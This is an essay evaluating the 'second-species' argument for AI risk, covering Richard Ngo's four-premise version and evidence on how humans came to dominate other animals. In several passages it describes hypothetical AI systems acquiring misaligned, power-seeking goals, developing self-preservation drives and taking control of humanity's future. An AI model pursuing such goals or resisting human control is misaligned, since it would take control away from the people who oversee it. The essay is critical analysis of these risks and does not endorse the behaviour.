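This argument is valid. Premises 1 and 2 together imply a general law about agents of a certain kind, and premises 3 to 5 imply that some AI agents will be of that kind. It follows that humans will lose control of their future and, by premise 6, that this loss will be a catastrophe.

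Premise 1 is a claim about history. AI Impacts lists evidence against it, including that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them. Even if premise 1 is true, premise 2 could be false, because humans have defences that gorillas lacked: they design the AI systems, can test them, and can pass laws about them.

The argument needs premise 4 even though, in the gorilla story, humans displaced gorillas while fighting one another. Gorillas could not ally themselves with one human nation against another, but humans might be able to use some AI systems to watch or restrain others. The argument has to assume that this would fail.

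An AI agent satisfies premise 5 if it pursues outcomes that people would resist and overcomes their resistance, even when it harms people only as a side effect. The premise excludes cases in which people hand over control willingly. AI Impacts covers those cases in a separate argument, in which AI systems become so much better at making decisions that people leave most decisions to them. The completed version therefore covers takeover but not the gradual replacement that Butler and Moravec described.

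Premise 6 requires the loss to be permanent as well as severe. AI Impacts points out that powerful countries today arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence. The comparison is imperfect, because the colonisers were no more intelligent than the people they ruled and some colonised peoples were almost destroyed, but it still gives a reason to distinguish domination from permanent ruin.

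Each extra premise is another claim that could be false. If each of the six is 95 per cent likely, the conclusion is at least 70 per cent likely, but if each is 80 per cent likely, they guarantee no minimum. The short versions seem more certain mainly because they don't state these assumptions. A defender also can't simply replace "will" with "could" throughout, because each premise could come true in some possible future without all of them coming true in the same one.

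### Brock's objection

In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), Mike Brock, who writes the newsletter *Notes from the Circus*, attacks the comparison as podcast guests commonly present it. Brock says that the gorilla gives listeners a picture of helplessness but does not establish which abilities would put people in the gorilla's position. An argument would have to identify what the machine can do and explain how this becomes power over people who may oppose it. Brock complains that speakers treat intelligence as a single quantity. They move from saying that a machine is better at a task to saying that it is generally smarter, and then that it pursues a future of its own choosing, until several claims have been "compressed into a comparative adjective".

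The completed version undoes the compression by stating each of these claims separately, so a critic can reject one without rejecting the others. It also avoids the word "intelligence". Brock notes that the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, whereas Bostrom means roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. The completed version needs neither definition, but it does need a full list of the tasks that gave humans control, and "planning, inventing and cooperating" is only a partial list.

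Brock's main demand remains unmet, because Premise 2 is the claim that superior ability would become control, with no account of how. This objection is not decisive, since people can reasonably believe that something works before they know how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, but they had seen it work in many patients. The second-species argument rests on a single case, so a defender needs to explain the mechanism. Until someone does, Brock is right that the comparison alone should not convince anybody.

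Brock also thinks that intelligence cannot be properly understood apart from conscious involvement in the world. The completed version of the argument does not depend on whether this is true. It only requires agents that choose actions for their expected effects, and Brock accepts that software can do that, and can do destructive work, without any experience of wanting something.

### How the short versions persuade

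Grace and Young also tested how the public responds to such arguments. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, published in September 2024, describes four polls of about 570 Americans in all, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again. Ten of the arguments came from the AI Impacts list. The eleventh was a control, presented as describing a threat to humanity, but its only point was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

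In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve kept them the same. Grace and Young removed the counterarguments for the main poll, in which 20 per cent of people raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and 65 per cent kept them the same. The average estimate started at 24 per cent, and the genuine arguments raised it by about 1.3% (probably percentage points).

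The second-species argument ranked between fourth and sixth of the ten arguments at raising people's estimates of AI risk. The top three were about human affairs getting out of control: people with conflicting values gaining great power, dangerous new technologies, and events moving too fast for human choice. An appeal to expert opinion did worst. This ranking is weak evidence, because if the main poll was split evenly, only about 45 people read each argument, and AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy".

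The music argument was among the worst at raising estimates of the danger but received the third-highest rating for being compelling. People's ratings in this poll did not even separate arguments about the danger from one that had nothing to do with it. A few lines of counterargument also reversed the overall direction of opinion, although the arguments themselves had not changed. Both results suggest that how persuasive people find an argument doesn't show whether it is sound.

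Longer exposure seems to have a larger effect. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, on the blog *Slate Star Codex*, reports an earlier experiment in which reading a long essay on AI risk moved opinions by about half a point on a ten-point scale. About two-thirds of the effect remained after a month, and the choice of essay made no major difference.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how estimates of the risk changed after an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk on why advanced AI threatens extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little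 about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, two lowered their estimates and the rest did not change theirs.

These people had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker helped to write the study. They also had to assume, when answering the survey question, that AI companies would face little outside interference. The study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments rather than the speaker or the occasion. If the contrast between newcomers and experts held up, it would suggest that the case is most persuasive to people who have not yet heard the replies, but two experts who changed their minds are too few to establish that.

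*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those invited. Field randomly gave each participant one of four readings: an excerpt from Russell, Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a vivid near-term scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants liked Russell's excerpt best, but no reading changed their views by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so Field could easily have missed a small effect.

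Field found two clusters of belief among experts. Some see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than a tool, and expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Experts who knew more of the safety literature were more likely to hold the second view. Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this literature, but people who already find the danger plausible also have more reason to read it. Experts who see AI as a tool reject premise 5, that AI agents will use their ability against human wishes, and a better account of how humans came to dominate gorillas would give them no reason to accept it.

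## Richard Ngo's four-premise version

Richard Ngo's version of the argument also assumes that AI systems will have goals of their own, and of its four premises, he was least sure of this one. Ngo had been a research engineer at DeepMind and was moving to a doctorate when he published *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), which is about 15,000 words long. He was dissatisfied with the existing arguments because the early ones had become less relevant to modern machine learning, in which people train a system on data instead of programming its behaviour by hand, and the newer ones were scattered and brief.

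### The four premises

Ngo claims that, "without a concerted effort to prevent it, there's a significant chance" that all of the following will turn out to be true:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will be misaligned with human ones. They will aim at outcomes that people don't want, and will come at the expense of what people do want.
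4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

The first three premises describe a kind of AI that will exist, and the fourth is that such AIs would gain control, which implies that humanity would lose it. Ngo needs fewer premises than the completed version partly because his cover less. He mentions in his introduction that intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, but none of his premises is about history, so someone who thinks humans owe their position mostly to culture or numbers could still accept all four. The premises also leave out the consequences of losing control, although Ngo adds in his introduction that humanity might lose the ability to create a valuable future.

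Ngo puts no figure on "significant", and his claim assumes no concerted effort to prevent disaster, so it would not be proved wrong if people made that effort and no disaster followed. AI companies now employ many people to work on alignment, so a reader in 2026 needs to know the chance of disaster given the effort people are actually making, which Ngo does not estimate. He also warns that many of his arguments would no longer apply if AI research moved away from machine learning.

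### Why AIs might become much more intelligent

Ngo starts by defining intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, a definition he credits to Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. A commenter objected that Legg had written of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Ngo replied that he had only meant to make Legg's definition more accessible, and that the word "cognitive" keeps a stronger body from counting as greater intelligence. The commenter also complained that if intelligence means success at achieving goals, more of it can never hurt, even though someone who can prove that they are not very clever may be easier to trust. Ngo liked this example and agreed that a definition based on mental processes would be more useful.

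Defining intelligence as success at achieving goals would also make the step from capability to control true almost by definition. Ngo avoids this in his conclusion by describing the AIs more narrowly, as much better than humans at "using generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world".

Ngo then contrasts two ways of building a system that can do many things: training it on each task separately, or training it to learn general skills that it then applies to tasks it has hardly seen. He compares the task-by-task approach to electricity, a general technology for which engineers still have to design a separate device for each use. This approach works where data is plentiful, as it was for the programs that mastered Go and StarCraft. It is unlikely to produce a good chief executive, because nobody has millions of examples of running a company for years. People can do such jobs because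 they reuse skills they acquired elsewhere, and humans evolved doing tasks quite unlike office work. Ngo's example of a machine that had begun to generalise in this way was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had learned to predict text but could pick up new tasks from a few examples.

A machine that generalised as well as a person would not necessarily go much further. Ngo notes that developers can enlarge a neural network far beyond the limits that biology sets for brains, and he adds three advantages that he thought other writers had neglected:

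- Copying an AGI would cost little once someone had trained it, so Ngo expects superintelligence to arrive as a group of AGIs and not as a single one.
- AGIs could learn from one another, as people do. Humans owe much of their ability to what earlier generations worked out and taught.
- AGIs could help to design better AGIs, which is Good's "explosion" adapted to machine learning.

Ngo thinks that in this last process, recursive improvement, an AGI would probably change the design or the training method and then train a successor, as human researchers do now, rather than rewrite its own code. Editing the connection strengths in its own network would be like a surgeon operating on a patient's brain to make them cleverer. Ngo found the need for a successor somewhat reassuring, because an AGI would have to solve much of the alignment problem before it could trust a successor to keep its goals,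 and the rest of the world might solve the problem first. But the AGI might be better at the research, or might be willing to risk training a successor with different goals.

How easily AIs can be copied also affects whether many of them would act together. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Ngo doubted that many AGIs would be much safer than one, because copies of the first would share its alignment or misalignment. Shared motives don't guarantee cooperation, however, since copies that each want the same thing for themselves may compete for it.

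### AI and human ability in December 2026

Ngo told Filan that machines can be more intelligent than people in the same way that they can be bigger, even though the comparison may come out differently for height, width and weight. The comparison is easiest when one side leads on every measure. AI systems are now far ahead of people on some measures of intelligence and behind on others.

Their lead is clearest in mathematics, where AI systems have now proved famous open problems. They look weaker at everyday professional work. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that, on tasks from its own work, models still fell short of the standard it expects of its staff. This is only one organisation's standard, and many human professionals might also miss it, but the finding counts against the claim that AIs are already much more intelligent than humans in general.

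Ngo had expected AIs to surpass people first at tasks that take minutes or hours, and only later at those that take six months or a year, such as long-term research or starting a company. The mathematical results suggest that a task's difficulty for AI also depends on how easily the work can be checked. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, so agents can try many approaches and learn at once which failed. There is no such check for whether a research report has found the right question or stressed the right result. Ngo's imaginary chief executive also lacks a quick check, since feedback on a strategy may take years.

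The tasks that keep people in control, such as running institutions and judging whom to trust, also can't be checked as quickly and certainly as a formal proof. But Ngo's premise is about what people will build, and the recent pace of progress makes it considerably easier to believe than it was in 2020.

### Why AIs might be agents with large-scale goals

One well-known argument is meant to show that intelligence alone implies having goals. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. A trader could charge it a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until it had no money left. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions, which rule out such cycles, acts as if it gave every outcome *o* a number, called its utility U(*o*), and chose the action *a* with the highest expected utility.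 Expected utility is the sum of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes. On this argument, a superintelligence would not let traders exploit it, so it would maximise expected utility, and would therefore have goals and pursue them relentlessly.

Ngo rejects this conclusion because every behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. Nobody would expect this robot to seek power, and a similar function can be constructed for any system. To predict dangerous behaviour, we need to know that the utility function concerns something like how much money the agent will own in fifty years, and the theorem doesn't establish that. A defender can add that training will favour simple goals about the outside world, but that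 claim needs its own evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had often discussed AI in terms of utility functions. Ngo told Filan that he, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and others had tried hard to work out Yudkowsky's precise argument and had "basically failed". Ngo came to think that Yudkowsky uses utility functions to point towards a future theory of intelligence and agency that nobody can yet state. Ngo may be reading Yudkowsky correctly, but nobody can use an unstated theory to show that AIs will have large-scale goals.

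Another approach, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, is to treat a system as a rational agent with goals and see whether this predicts what it does. Ngo finds it unhelpful here too. The method works on people because we already know roughly what people want, but we don't know that about a new kind of AI. We can use it to classify a system after watching it for a while, but not to predict what kind of system training will produce.

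Ngo lists six traits that make a system more agent-like. Each comes in degrees, and either a single AI or a group of AIs can have them.

| Trait | Meaning | How an intelligent system might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Its picture of the world includes itself and its own actions | It models physics or language without representing itself |
| Planning | It works out sequences of actions | It considers only a restricted type of plan, such as ways to divide up a question |
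| Consequentialism | It judges actions mainly by their results | It follows fixed rules, as people often do |
| Scale | It cares about distant and long-term effects | It cares only about the task at hand |
| Coherence | Its parts pursue the same goals | It has internal conflicts, or its members want different things |
| Flexibility | It changes its plans when circumstances change | It carries out a plan that it cannot rethink |

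A system could have all six traits and still be safe. If its goal were to remain subordinate to humans, it might never seek influence.

Ngo thinks AIs develop these traits only if training rewards them, not automatically as they become more intelligent. He can imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer but have none of the traits, much as the human visual system does sophisticated work without having any goals. But humans developed general intelligence by pursuing goals in an open-ended world, and AIs may need similar training to do demanding intellectual work. Competition with other agents would reward flexible, long-range planning even more strongly.

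Developers can also build a question-answering model into a larger system that plans and acts. By 2021 OpenAI was already working on WebGPT, which let its GPT models browse the internet. Projects like this suggest that people will build autonomous agents. They are much weaker evidence that those agents will have large-scale goals, since a model that looks things up to answer a question is still doing a task that people set it.

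Ngo expected larger goals because an AI may generalise its goals as well as its skills. Developers can train an AI only in settings that are small compared with the whole world. But if they always reward it for gathering resources there, it might come to want as many resources as possible everywhere. Whether this happens depends on which concepts the AI learns and how far it extends them. Ngo admitted that he could not predict either.

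### Why those goals might be misaligned

Ngo counts an AI as aligned if it tries to do what the relevant person wants. He doesn't require it to have the correct morality, because that would mix a technical problem with ethical and political ones. He worries mainly that training would give an AGI other motives, not that it would misunderstand people.

Ngo thinks this is the default outcome because human desires are "complex and nuanced" and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. In training, developers choose a measure of success, called an objective function, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the network so that it scores better. Ngo treats the objective function as one tool for shaping the AI's motives, and a blunt one, whereas many earlier writers had treated it as a statement of what the AI will want. Evolution similarly selected humans for leaving descendants,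 but humans came to want food, sex and friendship, and invented contraception.

Training can go wrong in two ways. In outer misalignment, the objective rewards the wrong thing, for instance because the people who grade an AI's answers can't foresee their long-term effects. In inner misalignment, the objective is fine but the AI acquires a different goal that scored equally well in training. Ngo thinks the likelihood of inner misalignment depends on which goals are useful during training and how complicated they are. Gaining influence, for example, might help with nearly every training task, and it is a much simpler goal than "do what these people would want on reflection", so training may produce it first. To prevent this, developers would need training cases in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, and such cases are hard to produce. They could also inspect the network directly,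 but Ngo expected that to be difficult.

The complexity of human desires is the less convincing half of this case. In 2022 Ngo told Filan that by "aligned" he meant roughly "obedient", so an aligned system follows the intention behind an instruction and then waits for the next one. An assistant can do that without knowing everything its employer values. The weakness of training remains a problem even by this modest standard, because an AI might behave obediently in training for several reasons, and the training score doesn't show which.

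In the same interview Ngo said that by "misaligned" he meant roughly "power-seeking". This is a much stronger claim than his original premise, because an AI might have a goal people dislike, such as flattering them, without trying to gain power. If misaligned AIs seek power by definition, it is easier to argue that they would gain control, but harder to show that training will produce them.

### How confident Ngo was

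Ngo was most confident that people would build AIs much more intelligent than humans (premise 1). He was next most confident that misaligned agents of this kind would gain control (premise 4), citing their superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination. He was less confident that the AIs' goals would be misaligned (premise 3), and least confident that the AIs would be agents with large-scale goals (premise 2). Each judgement assumes that the earlier premises on his list are true. In symbols, P(1) > P(4 | 1, 2, 3) > P(3 | 1, 2) > P(2 | 1), and the chance that all four premises are true is the product of these numbers. Experts who expect AI to remain a tool are disputing premise 2, the one Ngo was least confident in.

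Ngo worried in particular that his claims about AI goals relied too much on anthropomorphism, or treating machines as if they were people, but he did not see how else to reason about generally intelligent systems. People expect AGI to be important because intelligence made such a difference to human history, but Ngo pointed out that humans also had a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". Without it, he thought, they would have achieved nothing with their intelligence. This is a good reason to study what will motivate AIs, but it also weakens the comparison with humans, because evidence that machines are becoming more intelligent is not evidence that they have such a drive. Humans got theirs from natural selection, while machines would have to get it from training or from the people who use them.

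People can draw a modest claim or a stronger one from an argument like Ngo's. The modest claim is that once AIs far surpass people, history becomes mainly the story of AIs. The stronger claim is about how soon this will happen, how fast the change will be, and whether people can do anything useful about it now.

The modest claim needs very little of Ngo's argument. If AIs eventually do most of the world's thinking, they will be the main actors in its history even if they serve people faithfully. Someone could accept this but expect it to take three centuries, in which case there might be no reason to work on it today. Ngo's four premises contain no dates, so they don't establish whether there is a reason to work on it now, though his hedge about a concerted effort does assume that effort could help.

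Ngo separates how likely the argument is to be correct from how seriously people should take it. He borrows an analogy from Russell, in which humanity receives a message that aliens will land within the next century. The message might be false and the aliens might be friendly, but people should still prepare. But Ngo thinks it misleading to claim that AI safety would remain a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were much less than one per cent, because a figure that low would suggest that the basic concepts were confused and that people needed to sort those out first.

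### Ngo's later views

Ngo later grew less sure how hard alignment would be. In a written debate published in 2021, he disagreed with Yudkowsky about this. He was uncertain over a broad range of possibilities and thought that, on some of the most important variables, the previous decade's evidence suggested an easier problem. He kept his premise about misaligned goals, and in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022) he still thought it likely that AGIs would by default pursue goals people would find undesirable. He complained that earlier presentations, including his own, had mostly argued from abstract principles.

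He also gave Filan two reasons for hope. The first was that training might leave AIs without the ambitions that would maximise their score. Breeders have selected dogs for generations, and in theory a dog that took over the world would satisfy its breeder's criteria extremely well, but nobody worries about this because selection doesn't push dogs' motives in that direction. The second was that AIs might overtake people at useful research before they overtake them at gaining power, because humans evolved to expand into new territory, gather resources and fight, but not to do mathematics. Ngo still expected AIs to surpass humans at all of these things eventually.

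When Filan asked about the sources of his concern, Ngo attributed roughly 50 per cent to alignment and 25 per cent to related governance failures. The remaining 25 per cent came from misuse and conflicts set off by technological change, which the second-species argument doesn't cover.

Ngo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI and has since resigned to become an independent researcher, according to the podcast Manifold. In a recent essay, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, he argues that people working on alignment did a great deal to speed up AI. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developers train it to produce answers people prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop the method, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, whose success brought many billions of dollars into the field. Paul Christiano,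 one of those researchers, replies that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo counters with an OpenAI result in which people preferred a model trained on human feedback to one more than a hundred times larger that had learned from examples.

Ngo doesn't claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world. But if he is right about its cause, some of the effort meant to prevent his four premises from coming true helped bring about the first. He now thinks AGI is much closer than it was, but he doesn't expect a "software-only singularity", in which AIs improve one another very rapidly without needing more hardware.

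He also thinks that researchers have come this far without learning anything fundamentally new about what intelligence is. The premise about large-scale goals therefore still lacks a theory of agency, as it did in 2020, and Ngo has become interested in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, as a way to align AIs built from neural networks. In the comments on an earlier essay in the same series, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, one critic doubts that something as complicated as intelligence can have a theory like those of physics. One reply is that people could have said the same about motion before Newton.

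## Did intelligence give humans control over other species?

In the gorilla story, humans control other animals because humans are more intelligent, though Ngo's premises include no claim about history. AI Impacts lists the objection that human dominance may owe less to individual cleverness than to people's ability to store and communicate information through culture and artefacts. If so, a machine could be cleverer than any person and still lack the ability that put humans in charge.

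### Three explanations of human dominance

In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) attributes human success mainly to individual reasoning, which he says humans use to overcome the fixed defences of plants and animals. An antelope's speed and a plant's poison evolved over many generations. A person who understands cause and effect can invent a trap, or a way to remove the poison, within a lifetime, and the antelope and the plant cannot evolve new defences that quickly. Pinker thinks language and social life evolved alongside this ability.

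Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. But they argue that this isn't enough to explain human success, which they attribute mostly to cumulative culture, the knowledge that people store and improve over generations. Suppose a hunter inherits a fairly good bow. A small random change has about an even chance of improving it, whereas a large one will usually make it worse. In a species that cannot imitate, improvements are lost when the animal that made them dies, but the hunter's children can start from his best bow. They can also copy a better way of lashing the sinew from the next camp without knowing why it works. Over many generations, such improvements accumulate into tools that none of their users could have designed.

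Culture helps a population adapt only if it makes new knowledge easier to create, as it does when people improve on what they inherit. In the evolutionary models that Boyd and colleagues describe, if imitation only saves imitators the trouble of learning, they multiply until too few people are gathering fresh information. The population then adapts no better than one without imitation.

A third explanation is large-scale cooperation. *The origins of human cumulative culture* traces culture to the social life of hunter-gatherers, who move between camps, maintain wide networks and cooperate with people outside their families. These networks can hold far more knowledge than any of their members. Cooperation also gives people power directly. Inuit hunters, for example, worked in teams so they could watch many seals' breathing holes at once. But ants cooperate in huge colonies and do not control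 other species as humans do, so human control must also depend on something else, such as the ability to make new plans together.

### Children and apes on the same tests

Tomasello and Moll (2010) point out that if humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, even small children should do better at every kind of mental task. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports a test of this, which gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Children of that age can talk but have not yet learned to read or gone to school. In the physical tasks, participants tracked hidden rewards, compared quantities and used or chose tools. In the social tasks, they copied a demonstrated solution, followed someone's gaze or worked out what a person was trying to do.

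| Share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

About two-thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees on the social tasks came from learning from a demonstration, the skill that the cultural explanation depends on, although each participant had only three trials at it. On one physical task, using a stick to reach a reward, 74 per cent of chimpanzees succeeded, compared with only 23 per cent of children.

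The experiment is weaker evidence about adults. Human reasoning keeps developing long after the age of two and a half, and in adults it is hard to separate from what they have been taught. The children also beat the apes at three tasks that required them to judge causes before acting. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctive human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would fit Pinker's view. Humans also designed and ran the tests, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage. The researchers reply that the apes were bolder than the children with new objects and people, and that boldness did not predict scores on the social tasks.

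Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2011), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, looked directly for cumulative culture. They built a puzzle box with three stages, each depending on the one before. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for children aged three and four.

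One of 33 chimpanzees reached the third stage of the box within 30 hours, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. Of the 35 children, 15 reached it within two and a half hours. In each of four other chimpanzee groups, the researchers trained one female to solve the whole box, but the others did little better after watching her. The children taught one another in 23 clear cases and gave away rewards 215 times, while the chimpanzees and capuchins did neither. All 15 children who reached the third stage had been taught, had received gifts or had mostly copied what others did. Seven of the eight children who solved nothing had no such help.

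These are correlations, and a sociable child who stays near the box will get both more help and more practice. Robert Kurzban and Clark Barrett suspect that skill at inferring causes and reading minds also affected the results (Parry 2012, *Why chimps didn't invent computers*). In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, a researcher named Horner accepts that humans are much better at cumulative culture but doubts that chimpanzees lack it entirely.

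Later work supports Horner's caution. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, found that chimpanzees could learn from others a skill they had failed to work out alone. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* reports the same for bumblebees. Boyd and colleagues wrote in 2011 that animal traditions involve only what individuals can learn alone, or combine a handful of such elements. That claim now looks too strong. There is also tentative evidence that animals accumulate knowledge over generations. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people moved to places where earlier herds had died out. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over generations they travelled further and got better at finding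 high pastures. None of this comes close to what humans have accumulated, but it suggests that humans differ from other animals in how much and how accurately they accumulate knowledge, and that they did not acquire a wholly new ability.

### Explorers who starved where others lived well

Boyd and colleagues also use history as a natural experiment. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-equipped ships, with three years' food and a large library, to look for the Northwest Passage. The ships became trapped in ice near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and every man died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost 1,000 years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew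 survived.

Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Netsilik and had about two years to find a way of living there. But a lack of local knowledge may not be the only reason they died. *Cannibalism*, a medical review, lists scurvy, botulism and lead poisoning from tinned food among the proposed causes of death. Boyd records in *Culture* that there were also 129 men to feed. The Inuit in that region lived in small groups, so perhaps no amount of skill would have saved all of Franklin's men.

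Henrich's 2016 lecture *The Secret of Our Success*, on his book of the same name, gives an Australian example. Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper's Creek on their way back from crossing the continent. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers then prepared nardoo themselves, apparently without the full local method, and grew weaker while eating plenty of it. Both died, but their companion John King lived with the Yandruwandha until rescuers came. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* also attributes the disaster partly to bad leadership, planning and luck.

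The history of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland is better evidence, because the people and the place stayed the same while their knowledge changed. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, fishing spears, and bows and arrows. The survivors remembered this equipment but could not make it. For about 40 years they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the fish in their streams, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing skills. The Polar Inuit adopted these skills at once, and their population grew again.

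So individual intelligence is not enough for people to live well wherever they go, though it may still be necessary. Amundsen learned things from the Netsilik in two winters that a chimpanzee could not have learned in a lifetime, and the ability to learn from a teacher is itself a kind of intelligence. The evidence counts against the idea that humans became dominant through individual reasoning, but leaves open whether they needed exceptional minds to acquire a culture.

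### Early humans, elephants and beetles

People 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but very little control over the planet. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) gives an estimate of perhaps a few hundred thousand people even 70,000 years ago, and there are now more than eight billion. The writer David Chapman, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, goes further and says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years.

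That is an exaggeration. People had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the latitude of Moscow by 40,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed, and no other ape has managed anything similar. But Chapman is right that innate intelligence changed too little to explain the huge growth in human power since then. Intelligence may explain why humans, and not chimpanzees, could build up so much knowledge. That knowledge and the size of the groups that used it better explain why human control grew when it did.

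AI systems may need less time than humans did to turn intelligence into power, because they start with much of what humans have written down, whereas early humans had to build up their knowledge from almost nothing.

If greater intelligence generally brought control, we would also expect more intelligent animals to control less intelligent ones across the animal kingdom, but there is no such pattern. Elephants do not dominate beetles, and the LessWrong post adds that chimpanzees share their forests with leopards, which quite often kill them.

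The usual reply is that intelligence brings control only above some threshold, perhaps the point at which a species can keep improving its tools and pass them on. That explains the elephants, but it also weakens the prediction about AI. Humans are already above the threshold, so a defender must show either that a higher threshold exists or that differences above the first still decide who has control. The post describes it as an open question whether anything like the divide between humans and chimpanzees will separate AI from humans. One commenter thinks no such divide is possible, because a species either accumulates culture or does not, and AI could only accumulate it faster.

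Faster learning alone may still be enough to give AI control over humans. Two societies that both accumulate knowledge can end up very unequal if one does so a hundred times faster, and human conquests suggest that such differences sometimes matter. The threshold reply therefore does not refute the second-species argument, but it does mean that the gap between humans and gorillas cannot show how large AI's advantage would be.

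### How humans drive species extinct

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues dispute the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They argue that extinctions usually come from changes in the environment rather than from a struggle for dominance. When one species destroys another, it does so by competing for the same resources, hunting the other too heavily, or altering its climate or habitat, none of which requires superior intelligence. In the Late Devonian period, over 350 million years ago, the spread of new plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

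This refutes any general law that the more intelligent species destroys the other. It weakens the gorilla story much less, because that story doesn't depend on a contest for rank. Defenders can also answer that the list describes how species die but doesn't explain why one species is so good at killing others. Californians hunted the state's grizzly bears to extinction by the 1920s. Hunting is on the list, but people could kill an animal stronger than themselves because they had rifles, traps and poison.

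Richards and colleagues also argue that none of the three causes applies to AI as it stands. They say AI systems do not compete with people for resources, because people supply their electricity and chips, and a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve the species that kept it running. They concede that this could change if machines ran everything from mining to chip-making, but they consider that a distant prospect and expect people to have many chances to intervene before then.

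### What humans still do not control

Humans only partly control other species. People eradicated smallpox, but mosquitoes still spread malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and bacteria keep evolving resistance to antibiotics. Humans don't decide whether most insects and microbes live or die. Klotz thinks general intelligence has not yet been shown to be an advantage on evolutionary timescales. Cyanobacteria, which gave the atmosphere its oxygen, are roughly three billion years old, and horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*.

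Klotz is measuring survival, which is not the same as control. Cyanobacteria have changed the planet more than humans have, but they did not choose among possible outcomes. Still, a gap in intelligence is a poor guide to control, since people are further ahead of bacteria than of gorillas but control bacteria much less. Gorillas are large, few and slow to breed, so people can find them, fence them in or kill them faster than they can recover. Bacteria are tiny and everywhere, and some can double their numbers in under an hour.

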